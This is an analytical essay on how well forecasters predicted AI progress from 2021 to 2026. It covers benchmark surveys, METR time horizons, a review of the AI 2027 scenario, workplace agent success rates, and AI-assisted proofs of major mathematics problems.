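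Driving demands more reliability than benchmarks do, so a network can astonish people who grade its average answer and still look hopeless to those who must plan for its worst one. A model that answers 99.9% of questions correctly has saturated almost any test, but a car that made one dangerous mistake every thousand miles would be useless, since American drivers have a police-recorded crash roughly once every half a million miles. Marcus's example was a Tesla that failed to recognise a person standing in the road with a stop sign, a scene too rare to have been well represented in its training.

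In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve. He expected programmers to still decide what the code should do.

The six months ended in September 2025, and in October Amodei said that the forecast had come true within Anthropic and at several companies it worked with. The known figures elsewhere were much lower. In April, Microsoft had said that AI wrote 20–30% of its code, and Google had put its own figure at well over 30%. Simone Daniotti and colleagues, who trained a program to recognise AI-written code, estimated that AI wrote about 30% of the Python functions that American programmers published on GitHub at the end of 2024. That share would have had to triple in nine months for the industry as a whole to reach 90% by September,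 and no available evidence suggests that it did.

The evidence about Anthropic itself is weaker than Amodei's statement. In January 2026 the company told Fortune that AI wrote between 70% and 90% of its code, although some of its engineers said they no longer wrote any by hand. The share depends on whether it includes throwaway scripts or only code that goes into products, and on whether a line that a person corrects still counts as written by AI. Amodei had said "the code" without limiting it to his own company, and on that reading both the six-month forecast and the suggestion about twelve months were wrong. As a forecast about the firms that adopted the tools fastest, it was only months too early.

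## 2024 to 2026: forecasts one year ahead, and the gap between tests and work

Amodei's forecast about code was hard to score because nobody had agreed beforehand what to count. AI Digest's late-2024 survey had a rule for settling each of its eleven questions. Respondents forecast five benchmark scores, four risk ratings, the revenue of three AI companies and the level of public concern about technology, all for the end of 2025.

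### The survey for 2025

Epoch AI helped to analyse the answers. Most of the 421 respondents had found the survey through AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. Nearly three-quarters had some professional or academic experience of AI, though usually five years or less. Half expected high-level machine intelligence (unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. Such a group was more likely than most to overestimate a year of progress.

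| Benchmark | Tasks | Best score at the start | With o3 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine-learning problems | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | 55.0% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Professional cybersecurity contests | 35% | – | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple jobs on a computer | 24.5% | – | 60% | 72.6% |
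| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics problems | 2.0% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

(On RE-Bench, 0 is the performance of the code that the system starts with and 1 is that of a human expert.)

The median forecast was closer to the result than the no-change baseline on all five benchmarks, even when that baseline started from o3's scores. Forecasters did much better than in 2021 and 2022, and their errors included both overestimates and underestimates.

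OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, which helped the forecasters. Earlier respondents had expected a FrontierMath score below o3's 24%, so the almost perfect forecast of 40% depended heavily on those who answered later. AI Digest took several weeks to update the survey's reference scores, and some respondents still reasoned from the old ones.

The forecasters' largest error was on Cybench. Some of the respondents who explained their answers had not extended the existing trend and said only that the test was hard. Others expected companies not to publish high scores, because these would suggest that their models were good at hacking. The OSWorld result was 66.3% when Epoch AI published its analysis, but a correction raised it to 72.6% and doubled the forecasters' error.

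Respondents who overestimated SWE-bench Verified scores had argued that scores usually rise quickly once they reach the steep part of the curve, and that companies tuned their models to this test. Epoch AI found those arguments sound and was puzzled that scores stopped near 80%. It doubted that faulty questions were to blame. But in February 2026 OpenAI audited 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and reported that at least 59.4% of those had tests that rejected correct solutions. These faulty problems make up about 16% of the whole benchmark, so the forecast score of 88% may have been nearly impossible to reach honestly.

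People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores, but they were no more accurate than the others. One-year accuracy was therefore little help in deciding whose view of the next decade to trust more. The same was true of forecasts about catastrophic risks in the 2022 tournament.

The questions about risk used the levels that OpenAI assigned to its own models. Respondents gave a median probability of 60% that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. Many respondents had correctly doubted that models would invent new kinds of biological threat, but OpenAI's rule also covered meaningful help to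 people with basic training. OpenAI dropped the fourth category, persuasion, during the year.

Respondents' forecasts were least accurate for revenue. They expected the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, but it reached $30.4 billion. The survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion was partly out of date, and the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents said they expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold from the true figure. Even tripling from there would have brought it to only $19.2 billion.

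### A panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a similar exercise with more specialists. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters, along with members of the public. At the end of 2025 they forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Soon after the survey closed on 20 December, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%.

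Benjamin Todd, the founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours and a member of the panel, puts the best score by the end of 2025 much higher, at 53% (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The problems on LiveCodeBench Pro change over time, and the institute's 33% is for those from the third quarter of 2025. According to a comment on the institute's post, the hard section had only 15 problems and GPT-5.2 solved five of them, so each problem is worth almost seven percentage points and 53% would be eight out of 15. The gap could come from a different set of problems, a different model or luck.

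The jump looks less dramatic when the earlier models' results are combined. According to the same comment, each of the four leading models had solved one problem when the panel answered, but together they had solved three, so GPT-5.2 added two to the combined total. The median forecast for 2026, 14% or about two problems, was still clearly too low.

Todd expected a top FrontierMath score of 32% by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but the top score had reached 40% by the end of 2025, and he reports that it reached 94% by September 2026.

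In October 2026 Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts, his own and other people's. He judged that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and AI experts somewhat less. He thought the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic, because what they promised in six months took six to 18. "Slightly" is lenient, since 18 months is three times as long as they promised. Results for three of his own five formal forecasts were within his ranges or still on course to be. His other two forecasts, on FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, were far too low.

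Todd scored himself and chose which forecasts to discuss, but he included measures other than tests. Most of the panel expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high.

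### Straight lines and odds

Todd gives two reasons for his low forecasts. Progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster pace would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the slower and faster trends. He also thought about scores in the wrong units. He now says a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

The reason lies in the S-shaped curves that Epoch AI uses to link capability to benchmark scores. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted such curves to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Rearranging the formula for the curve gives:

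ln(score / (1 − score)) = k(c − m)

The left side is the log-odds of the score. On the right, c is again the system's capability, and m and k are the curve's midpoint and steepness. Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models rose by about the same amount each year. If that continues, the log-odds, unlike the percentage score, will rise in a straight line.

FrontierMath shows how much the choice of scale matters. The best score rose from 2% to 40.7% during 2025. A straight line adds another 38.7 points in 2026 and ends the year at 79%. In odds, the score rose from 1 to 49 (0.0204) to 0.686, a 34-fold increase. A log-odds line multiplies the odds by the same factor in 2026 and ends the year at 23 to 1, or 96%. By the end of September, the straight line would have reached 70% and the log-odds line 91%. Todd's figure for that month is 94%.

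It is an impressive match, but it rests on only two points and on choosing the method after seeing the result. The starting point is also debatable. Starting from o3's 24% instead changes the answer completely:

| Score at the end of 2024 | Score at the end of 2025 | Straight line, end of 2026 | Log-odds, end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (before o3) | 40.7% | 79% | 96% |
| 24% (o3, reported by OpenAI) | 40.7% | 57% | 60% |

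Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, also corrected many of the problems in June 2026, so scores from before and after that date may not be strictly comparable. The case for log-odds rests on the general curve shape that many benchmarks share, and FrontierMath is only one example.

New tests are harder to forecast by either method. Ho and colleagues suspect their curves overestimate the difficulty of the newest tests, because most scores on them are still close to zero.

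### Measuring tasks in hours

A benchmark scored as a percentage stops measuring progress once systems score close to 100. METR, a research group in Berkeley, California, proposed a scale without that limit, called the time horizon, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A system's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The system itself may be much faster or slower.

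METR collected 170 tasks in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, from jobs of a few seconds to research problems that take a day. It used people with the relevant skills, but no prior knowledge of the particular task, to estimate how long each one takes. It then ran AI systems on the same tasks and fitted a curve to each system's successes and failures. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, set out the formula, which amounts to:

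odds of success = (h / t)^β

Here t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the system succeeds half the time, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. For a system with a 50% horizon of one hour and a β of 1, the curve looks like this:

| Time the task takes a person | Chance that the system succeeds |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 95% |
| 15 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
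| 4 hours | 20% |
| 20 hours | 5% |

The 80% horizon of this system is a quarter of its 50% horizon. Real systems in early 2025 showed a similar decline in success on longer tasks. Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months* reports that these systems completed nearly all tasks that take people less than four minutes and about 10% of those that take more than four hours.

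METR's original paper found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, using a revised set of tasks, METR put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. Two months later it changed its modelling assumptions, which lowered the horizon estimates for recent systems by up to 20%. Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by 3.3 in a year, compared with 17 for doubling every 89 days. Ho and colleagues matched their capability scale to METR's horizons and found an intermediate doubling time of four or five months.

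The recent rate is uncertain because METR has been running out of hard tasks. It needs plenty of tasks that a system fails in order to locate the point where the system succeeds half the time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed some of METR's hardest tasks. METR estimated its horizon at 12 hours, twice that of the previous leader, but *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the margin of error ran from 5 to 66 hours. That range covers about 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months. METR now considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with its present tasks.

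The 80% horizon is shorter and therefore easier to measure. In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast the longest 80% horizon METR would report by the end of the year, from a baseline of 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Todd, who had expected six hours, dates this result to April.

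The experts had in effect forecast a return to the old trend, since going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. Their longer forecast was slower still. They gave an even chance that the 80% horizon would reach eight hours by 2030, while the superforecasters' date was 2028. Eight hours is less than one and a half doublings from 3 hours 6 minutes, which takes ten months at the old rate. The experts must either have expected progress to slow sharply or not have worked out what the trend implied.

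Ge and colleagues argued in February 2026 that a slowdown fitted METR's data just as well as exponential growth. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the horizons of 15 leading models and found that it was steepest in June 2025. Such a curve levels off at twice its height at the steepest point. GPT-5, released two months after that point, had a horizon of about three hours, so the curve implied a ceiling of roughly six. METR's central estimates for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview then came in well above six hours.

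Ge and colleagues also proposed a model in which basic ability and reasoning each follow a separate S-curve and multiply each other's effect. The model put the turning point for reasoning in June 2026, so the results of early 2026 don't count against it. It also explains how a series of separate inventions can look like one smooth exponential as long as new inventions keep coming. They said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a firm forecast of their own.

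### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and become far more capable than people. It contained dozens of numbers that anyone could check, though many readers treated it as science fiction. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who had both helped write the story, checked the numbers for the first nine months.

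For each measure, they calculated the pace of real progress as a percentage of the pace in the story. If the story had a measure reaching a certain level after eight months and it took twelve, the pace would be 67%. They grouped the measures into categories and averaged the results in several ways, which gave between 58% and 66% of the predicted pace. Their headline figure was about 65%. Counting every prediction separately gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered that a worse indicator. In July 2026, with more data, they raised the headline figure to about 75%.

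The results differed widely from one measure to another:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| An AI company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |

The time horizon is harder to grade. It was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by the forecasting model behind the story, but only 0.66 times the pace of the curve the AI Futures Project published. The two figures differ because the published curve contained an error. Readers in 2025 saw that curve, so 0.66 is the fairer grade for the forecast, though 1.04 is a better measure of the model's quality. Another measure, how much AI speeds up research on AI software, fell behind the forecast mainly because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate of the starting value.

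Progress at 65% of the predicted pace delays events modestly, but it leaves a quantity that grows exponentially far below its predicted level. The story's dramatic year, 2027, begins 21 months after publication and ends 33 months after it. Dividing those intervals by 0.65 moves that year's events to the period from late 2027 to mid-2029. A quantity predicted to double six times in two years should become 64 times as large, but at 65% of the pace it doubles 3.9 times and becomes only 15 times as large.

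The grading covers the easy part of the story, in which AI improves at roughly its recent rate. No result from 2025 could confirm or refute the story's central claim that progress will accelerate enormously once machines do the research.

### Tests and work

METR's paper lists several ways its tasks differ from most jobs. A program can score every answer, no task involves working or competing with other agents, few require careful use of a limited resource, and few penalize a mistake. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* concludes that the results are almost useless for predicting whether AI will replace office workers. Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* objects that a 50% success rate is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software. If β is 1, a system that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks succeeds 95% of the time only on tasks of about 50 minutes.

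Until 2026, critics had little workplace data to compare with test results. Then OpenAI and Google published figures on how often AI agents succeed at the tasks their own researchers give them. In November, the technologist and writer Ramez Naam compared these figures with the benchmarks in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after raising OpenAI's figure to allow for unclear requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. Estimates based on benchmarks are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long, and the original *AI 2027* curve is more than 100 times too high. He adds that the gap is growing.

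OpenAI's own posts support much of this. In September OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) described the method. An AI classifier went through researchers' sessions with coding agents, estimated how long each task would have taken a person and judged whether the agent had succeeded, leaving out cases where the outcome was unclear. Success rates had risen since January, but over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. In November OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) gave success rates for agents working on their own:

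| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

METR's formula converts these four numbers into rough time horizons, if we take the middle of each range as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, while the 80% horizon rises only from 13 minutes to 16, close to Naam's estimate. At a 50% success rate, OpenAI's agents were therefore improving about as fast as the benchmarks suggest, with the horizon doubling every five months, but at 80% they had hardly improved. So whether the gap between tests and work is growing depends on how reliable the work has to be.

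The 80% figures are much less reliable, because they come from extending a curve far beyond the data. If the October success rate on the longest tasks had been 32% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 28 minutes instead of 16. Naam used more of OpenAI's data than these four numbers, but small errors can still change any estimate of this kind substantially.

Differences between types of task may explain why 80% is so hard to reach. OpenAI reports that agents succeeded at 79% of requests to monitor a training run, 35% of requests to launch one, and 25% of requests to write code for the systems that serve its models to users. If agents fail at some kinds of work three times out of four, their average can stay below 80% even for short tasks. A single time horizon would then be inaccurate for both the work they do well and the work they do badly.

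Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) also fits Naam's broad picture. Google found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research. Agents had begun to automate parts of the work, but people remained involved.

A small experiment suggests that AI agents lack judgement in open-ended research. Researchers at Princeton and elsewhere gave agents the main questions from two unpublished AI papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The original authors reviewed the resulting papers and rejected both. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents proposed some impressive ideas but dropped them after trying them on poor or artificial data. They rarely changed direction afterwards and left more than half of their budget for using AI models unspent. The experiment covered only two papers,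 and the reviewers knew that a machine had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. But METR's tasks, which have clear goals and automatic scoring, would mostly miss such failures of judgement.

AI has had even smaller effects outside the laboratories. Todd says that, as he and most other forecasters had expected, it had not had a large effect on employment or economic output by October 2026. New graduates may be an exception. People with up to a year of experience made up about 7% of new hires at the largest technology companies in late 2025, compared with 15% in 2019 and 2023. Members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel disagreed about whether AI or the wider economy caused the drop.

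The public has also reacted less than enthusiasts expected. Respondents to AI Digest's survey predicted 2% of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The figure was about 0.6%, up from about 0.4%. Some predicted more than 5% because they expected alarm about jobs.

### Replies

Part of Naam's gap comes from differences in how familiar people were with the tasks. METR timed skilled people who were new to each task, whereas OpenAI's researchers know their own systems. METR has estimated that an expert who knows the material may be up to ten times as fast. If the full factor applies, the gaps shrink from 33 and 41 times to about three and four times. Naam mentions this factor and is right that it is too small to close the gap, but it could account for most of it.

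Another reply is that exponential growth soon makes up for a fixed gap. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which take 20 months at one doubling every four months and about three years at the old rate. On this view, performance on benchmarks is a few years ahead of performance at work but predicts it well enough. Naam answers that the gap isn't fixed. The OpenAI figures support him at a success rate of 80% but not at 50%.

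Success rates can also hide progress, because researchers give harder work to better agents. OpenAI noted in its September post that its researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. Sorting tasks by length removes only part of this effect, since two three-hour tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. In an investigation inside Anthropic, METR estimated that the company's models had been improving nearly twice as fast since October 2025, probably in large part because AI was helping with the research. But Naam cites economists who attribute much of the increase to higher spending.

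The strongest evidence that the tests measured something useful is that people pay for the results. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as saying that models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict, but more useful only at the rate sceptics predict. It suggests revenue as a possible counterexample, because revenue exceeded even the forecasts of people who expected very fast progress. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, because some customers are only experimenting. But when OpenAI asked its researchers, who have seen their agents fail many times, what they would give up to keep those agents for three months, the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power.

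An agent that fails half the time can still save time if its mistakes are quick to spot. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours and checking the agent's attempt takes 15 minutes. With a 46% success rate, the agent saves her an average of 83 minutes of work for those 15 minutes of checking. If checking takes an hour and a half, she loses about 7 minutes on average. The 50% horizon is a reasonable guide for work that is quick to check, but work that is slow to check, or that nobody checks, needs a much higher success rate.

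## 2021 to 2026: mathematics, where forecasts missed most

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its AI had solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, while its agents were still failing at most of its researchers' longer tasks. The typical AI researcher had not expected AI to solve such a problem until the 2050s. Forecasters had already underestimated how well AI would do in school mathematics contests, which are much easier than open problems and have clearer results.

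### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021 Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two researchers known for their work on AI risk, debated whether progress would be gradual or sudden. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy step by step before it far surpassed people. Yudkowsky thought the decisive change could come suddenly. They struggled to find anything to bet on. Yudkowsky thought Christiano's view made it more likely that the world economy would double within four years before AI ended the world. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but noted that if he lost, he might not have to pay until just before the world ended.

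Christiano and Yudkowsky chose the International Mathematical Olympiad for their bet. In this contest, some of the world's best school pupils have nine hours to solve six problems. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022). He gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would win gold in any contest from 2022 to 2025, and less than a 4% chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of gold above 16%.

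In 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system, solved four of the six problems with the help of a separate geometry program, which was enough for silver. One of the four was solved by only five of the 609 contestants, according to Dong-Ilbo's *AI, 수학 ‘100년 난제’ 해법 제시… 연구 조력자서 탐구자 진화* (2025). It still didn't count as the hardest problem under Christiano's terms. He had chosen problem 6, unless it was algebra and problem 3 was combinatorics, in which case he chose problem 3. That exception applied in 2024, and AlphaProof failed problem 3. It also took up to three days on a single problem.

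In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that its system had solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limits, scoring 35 points out of 42. DeepMind's new system, Gemini Deep Think, was a general reasoning model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language, and the Olympiad's own graders marked them. OpenAI chose three former medallists to mark its proofs independently, and they agreed on every score. Neither system solved problem 6, which was the hardest that year under Christiano's rule. The threshold for gold was 35, so one lost point would have meant silver, which Christiano had said would not change his mind. He accepted that an AI had won gold.

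| Forecaster | Probability of gold by 2025 | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 2.3% | 0.95 |
| Christiano | 8% | 0.85 |
| Domain experts, 2022 tournament | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Yudkowsky | 16% | 0.71 |

All four scored far worse than 0.25, the score for answering 50%. Traders on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, came closer. Soon after Christiano published the terms, one trader pushed the market's probability down from 58% to 40% and thought he was getting a good price.

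The result favours Yudkowsky by a factor of two, because he had given it twice the probability Christiano did. If no AI had won gold, the evidence would have favoured Christiano by a factor of only 0.92/0.84, or about 1.1. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would raise his probability of a very sudden takeover of progress by machines from about 30% to 50%.

Yudkowsky's forecast was better than Christiano's, but this was weak evidence that AI advances in leaps. Christiano pointed out beforehand that there was almost no trend to extrapolate and that few people had invested in proving theorems by machine, so a gold medal would not show whether progress is smooth in fields where many companies compete. One commenter thought that most people working in deep learning would have put the chance of a gold medal above 16%, and they did not all share Yudkowsky's view of the future. The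 results also look fairly gradual, with four problems solved in one year and five in the next.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Olympiad problems have known solutions before contestants see them, but an open problem may take decades to solve, and mathematicians may not know what answer to expect. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for each of seven open problems, the Millennium Prize Problems. Before 2026 mathematicians had solved only one, the Poincaré conjecture.

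In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 AI researchers who had published at leading conferences. According to Todd, their median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem of this kind in about 2054. Todd had put the chance of this happening by December 2027 at 7%. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040.

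The events of 2026 give little reason to fault the panel's forecast, which put a 60% chance on success by 2040, because an early success counts. That chance comes to about 6% a year if it is spread evenly over 15 years, so success in the first year or two was unlikely but not shocking. The question also counted help to human mathematicians, which is much easier to achieve than a solution by AI alone. The survey's median missed by far more, if at least one of the claims from 2026 holds up.

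Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw the progress. Schmidt made his forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Marcus's confidence now looks badly misplaced, but Schmidt's success is only modest evidence of forecasting skill, because Todd picked him out after the progress had happened. Even mathematicians impressed by AI expected slower progress. In November 2025 Kyu-Hwan Lee of the University of Connecticut told Dong-A Ilbo that AI was at the level of a clever graduate student and might reach that of a postdoctoral researcher within a few years.

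The sceptics had some good evidence that autumn. OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had solved ten problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, but the model had found existing solutions on the internet that other people had overlooked. Days later the company Harmonic announced that its Aristotle system had taken six hours to prove Erdős problem 124, which had been open for more than 30 years. The proof was valid, and a computer had checked it. But *KI-Beweis*, an article in the German magazine Spektrum, reports that there were two versions of the problem and that Aristotle had solved the easier one. The mathematician Terence Tao explained that Erdős had left out an important condition in two of his three papers on the problem, and that without this condition the result follows from one already known.

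Scores on hard problems with known answers were rising quickly at the same time. Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath, has 50 research-level problems. When Epoch AI launched it in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of them. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% and then solved the only problem that no AI had solved before, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

The two scores come from different versions of the test. In June 2026 Epoch AI published a corrected Tier 4 with 43 problems, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. If the same share of the original Tier 4 had been impossible to answer, removing those problems would have raised a score of 5% only to about 9%, so the corrections explain very little of the rise.

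OpenAI claimed to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in the same month that AI saturated Tier 4 of FrontierMath. Todd had reasonably thought that solving FrontierMath problems might be much easier than having new ideas, since whoever writes a question already knows that a solution exists and roughly how long it is.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians did not know whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, for example by reaching infinite speed somewhere within a finite time. OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (8 September 2026) that an internal AI system had proved that such a flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the system consisted of 10,000 agents running on an unreleased model.

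The Clay Institute accepts a proof of any one of four statements, which Google DeepMind's *Existence And Smoothness Of The Navier–Stokes Equation* sets out in a form that computers can check:

- A: flows in unlimited space always stay smooth
- B: flows in a space that repeats like wallpaper always stay smooth
- C: some flow in unlimited space breaks down
- D: some flow in a repeating space breaks down

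OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. Its example uses a smooth outside force to stir the fluid, which the official wording allows. It remains unknown whether a fluid can break down without such a force. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, OpenAI does not intend to claim the prize.

OpenAI published the proof as a paper and in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. In Lean, a mathematician writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms. A proof that passes establishes the theorem as written in the code. The kernel can't check whether that theorem is the famous one, or whether an accompanying paper contains the same argument.

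The second limitation soon mattered. NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reports that by 22 September mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but found the 166-page paper very hard to follow. On 6 October a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean code did not match the paper. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen still thinks the code reflects a real solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. By late October there was good evidence that the theorem is true, but the paper did not explain the proof that the computer had checked.

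This leap was less isolated than the survey's date of 2054 suggests. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at EPFL in Switzerland, told NPR that everyone had expected Navier–Stokes to be the next of the seven Millennium Prize problems to be solved. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had been working on it for about a year. AI had also become much more useful on smaller problems. Live Science's *'Predatory behavior'* counts substantial AI contributions to dozens of Erdős problems in the year before OpenAI's announcement. A general question about Millennium Prize problems probably made people think of the hardest ones. Forecasters who asked in 2025 which open problems were close to a solution could have given AI a better chance.

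OpenAI then made claims faster than mathematicians could examine them. On 6 October it released 722 manuscripts from the model that had produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Many included Lean proofs, but OpenAI warned that results without them could contain errors. On 26 October it announced three more results. It released the AI's arguments for two of them: a proof of the Kakeya conjecture, about the space needed to turn a needle, and a disproof of a widely believed limit on how fast algorithms can be. The third concerned another Millennium Prize problem, on whether the Yang–Mills theory of particle physics has a sound mathematical basis. OpenAI said its model had proved that the theory exists, but outsiders could not verify this because OpenAI gave the 1,147-page proof only to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced that it was correct before releasing it.

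### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the points where the zeta function equals zero. Some of these zeros are easy to find. If the hypothesis is true, all the others lie on the line where the real part is 1/2, and the prime numbers would be spread about as evenly as they can be. Many results in number theory depend on the hypothesis or on a more general version.

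On 20 November 2026 Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code, which he said proved the Riemann Hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* describes the approach. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov had proved a similar statement in a simpler setting, using a tool from calculus that fails for whole numbers. Alpöge said he replaced this tool with a series of transformations, and Claude determined how long the series had to be. He wrote that near the end Claude "far outpaced me", and that he was not yet an expert in the parts it had worked out.

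The following day, Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. These communities maintain Lean and Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics written in it. They checked four things:

1. The statement is the right one. It was already in Mathlib, and experts in number theory had examined it.
2. The code compiles. Dozens of people ran it without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
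3. The code proves that statement. Two independent tools compared Alpöge's theorem with Mathlib's and found them identical.
4. The proof is valid. Several checking programs accepted it, including some written by other people in different programming languages. Two of the programs come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one, provided that ordinary set theory is sound.

Together, these checks make a repeat of what happened with Erdős problem 124 very unlikely. For the certificate to be wrong, several separately written programs would have to share a flaw, or generations of experts would have to have misread the hypothesis.

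Some of the checks were still unfinished the next day. The Russian article *Гипотеза Римана* reports that on 22 November a public log kept by Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, showed a repeat check of the whole exported proof with Lean's standard kernel still running. The communities' statement, however, lists that kernel among the programs that had accepted the proof. The checks that had finished found no errors. They also covered the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet functions, a family that includes the zeta function, but not for wider classes of functions. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the verification and found nothing wrong.

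The Clay Institute moves much more slowly because it requires publication in a suitable place, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. According to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said in December that it had not decided whether to award Alpöge the prize and that its rules date from before AI. A forecasting question that depends on the institute's decision therefore can't resolve before late 2028, while one that requires only a certified Lean proof could have resolved in November 2026.

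Alpöge chose the approach and directed the work for about six weeks, so the proof clearly meets the panel's condition of substantial assistance but is a less clear case of AI solving a problem by itself. Anthropic described an earlier attempt in which Claude, working alone, failed to settle the hypothesis and produced a smaller result about the zeros.

### Why mathematics moved first

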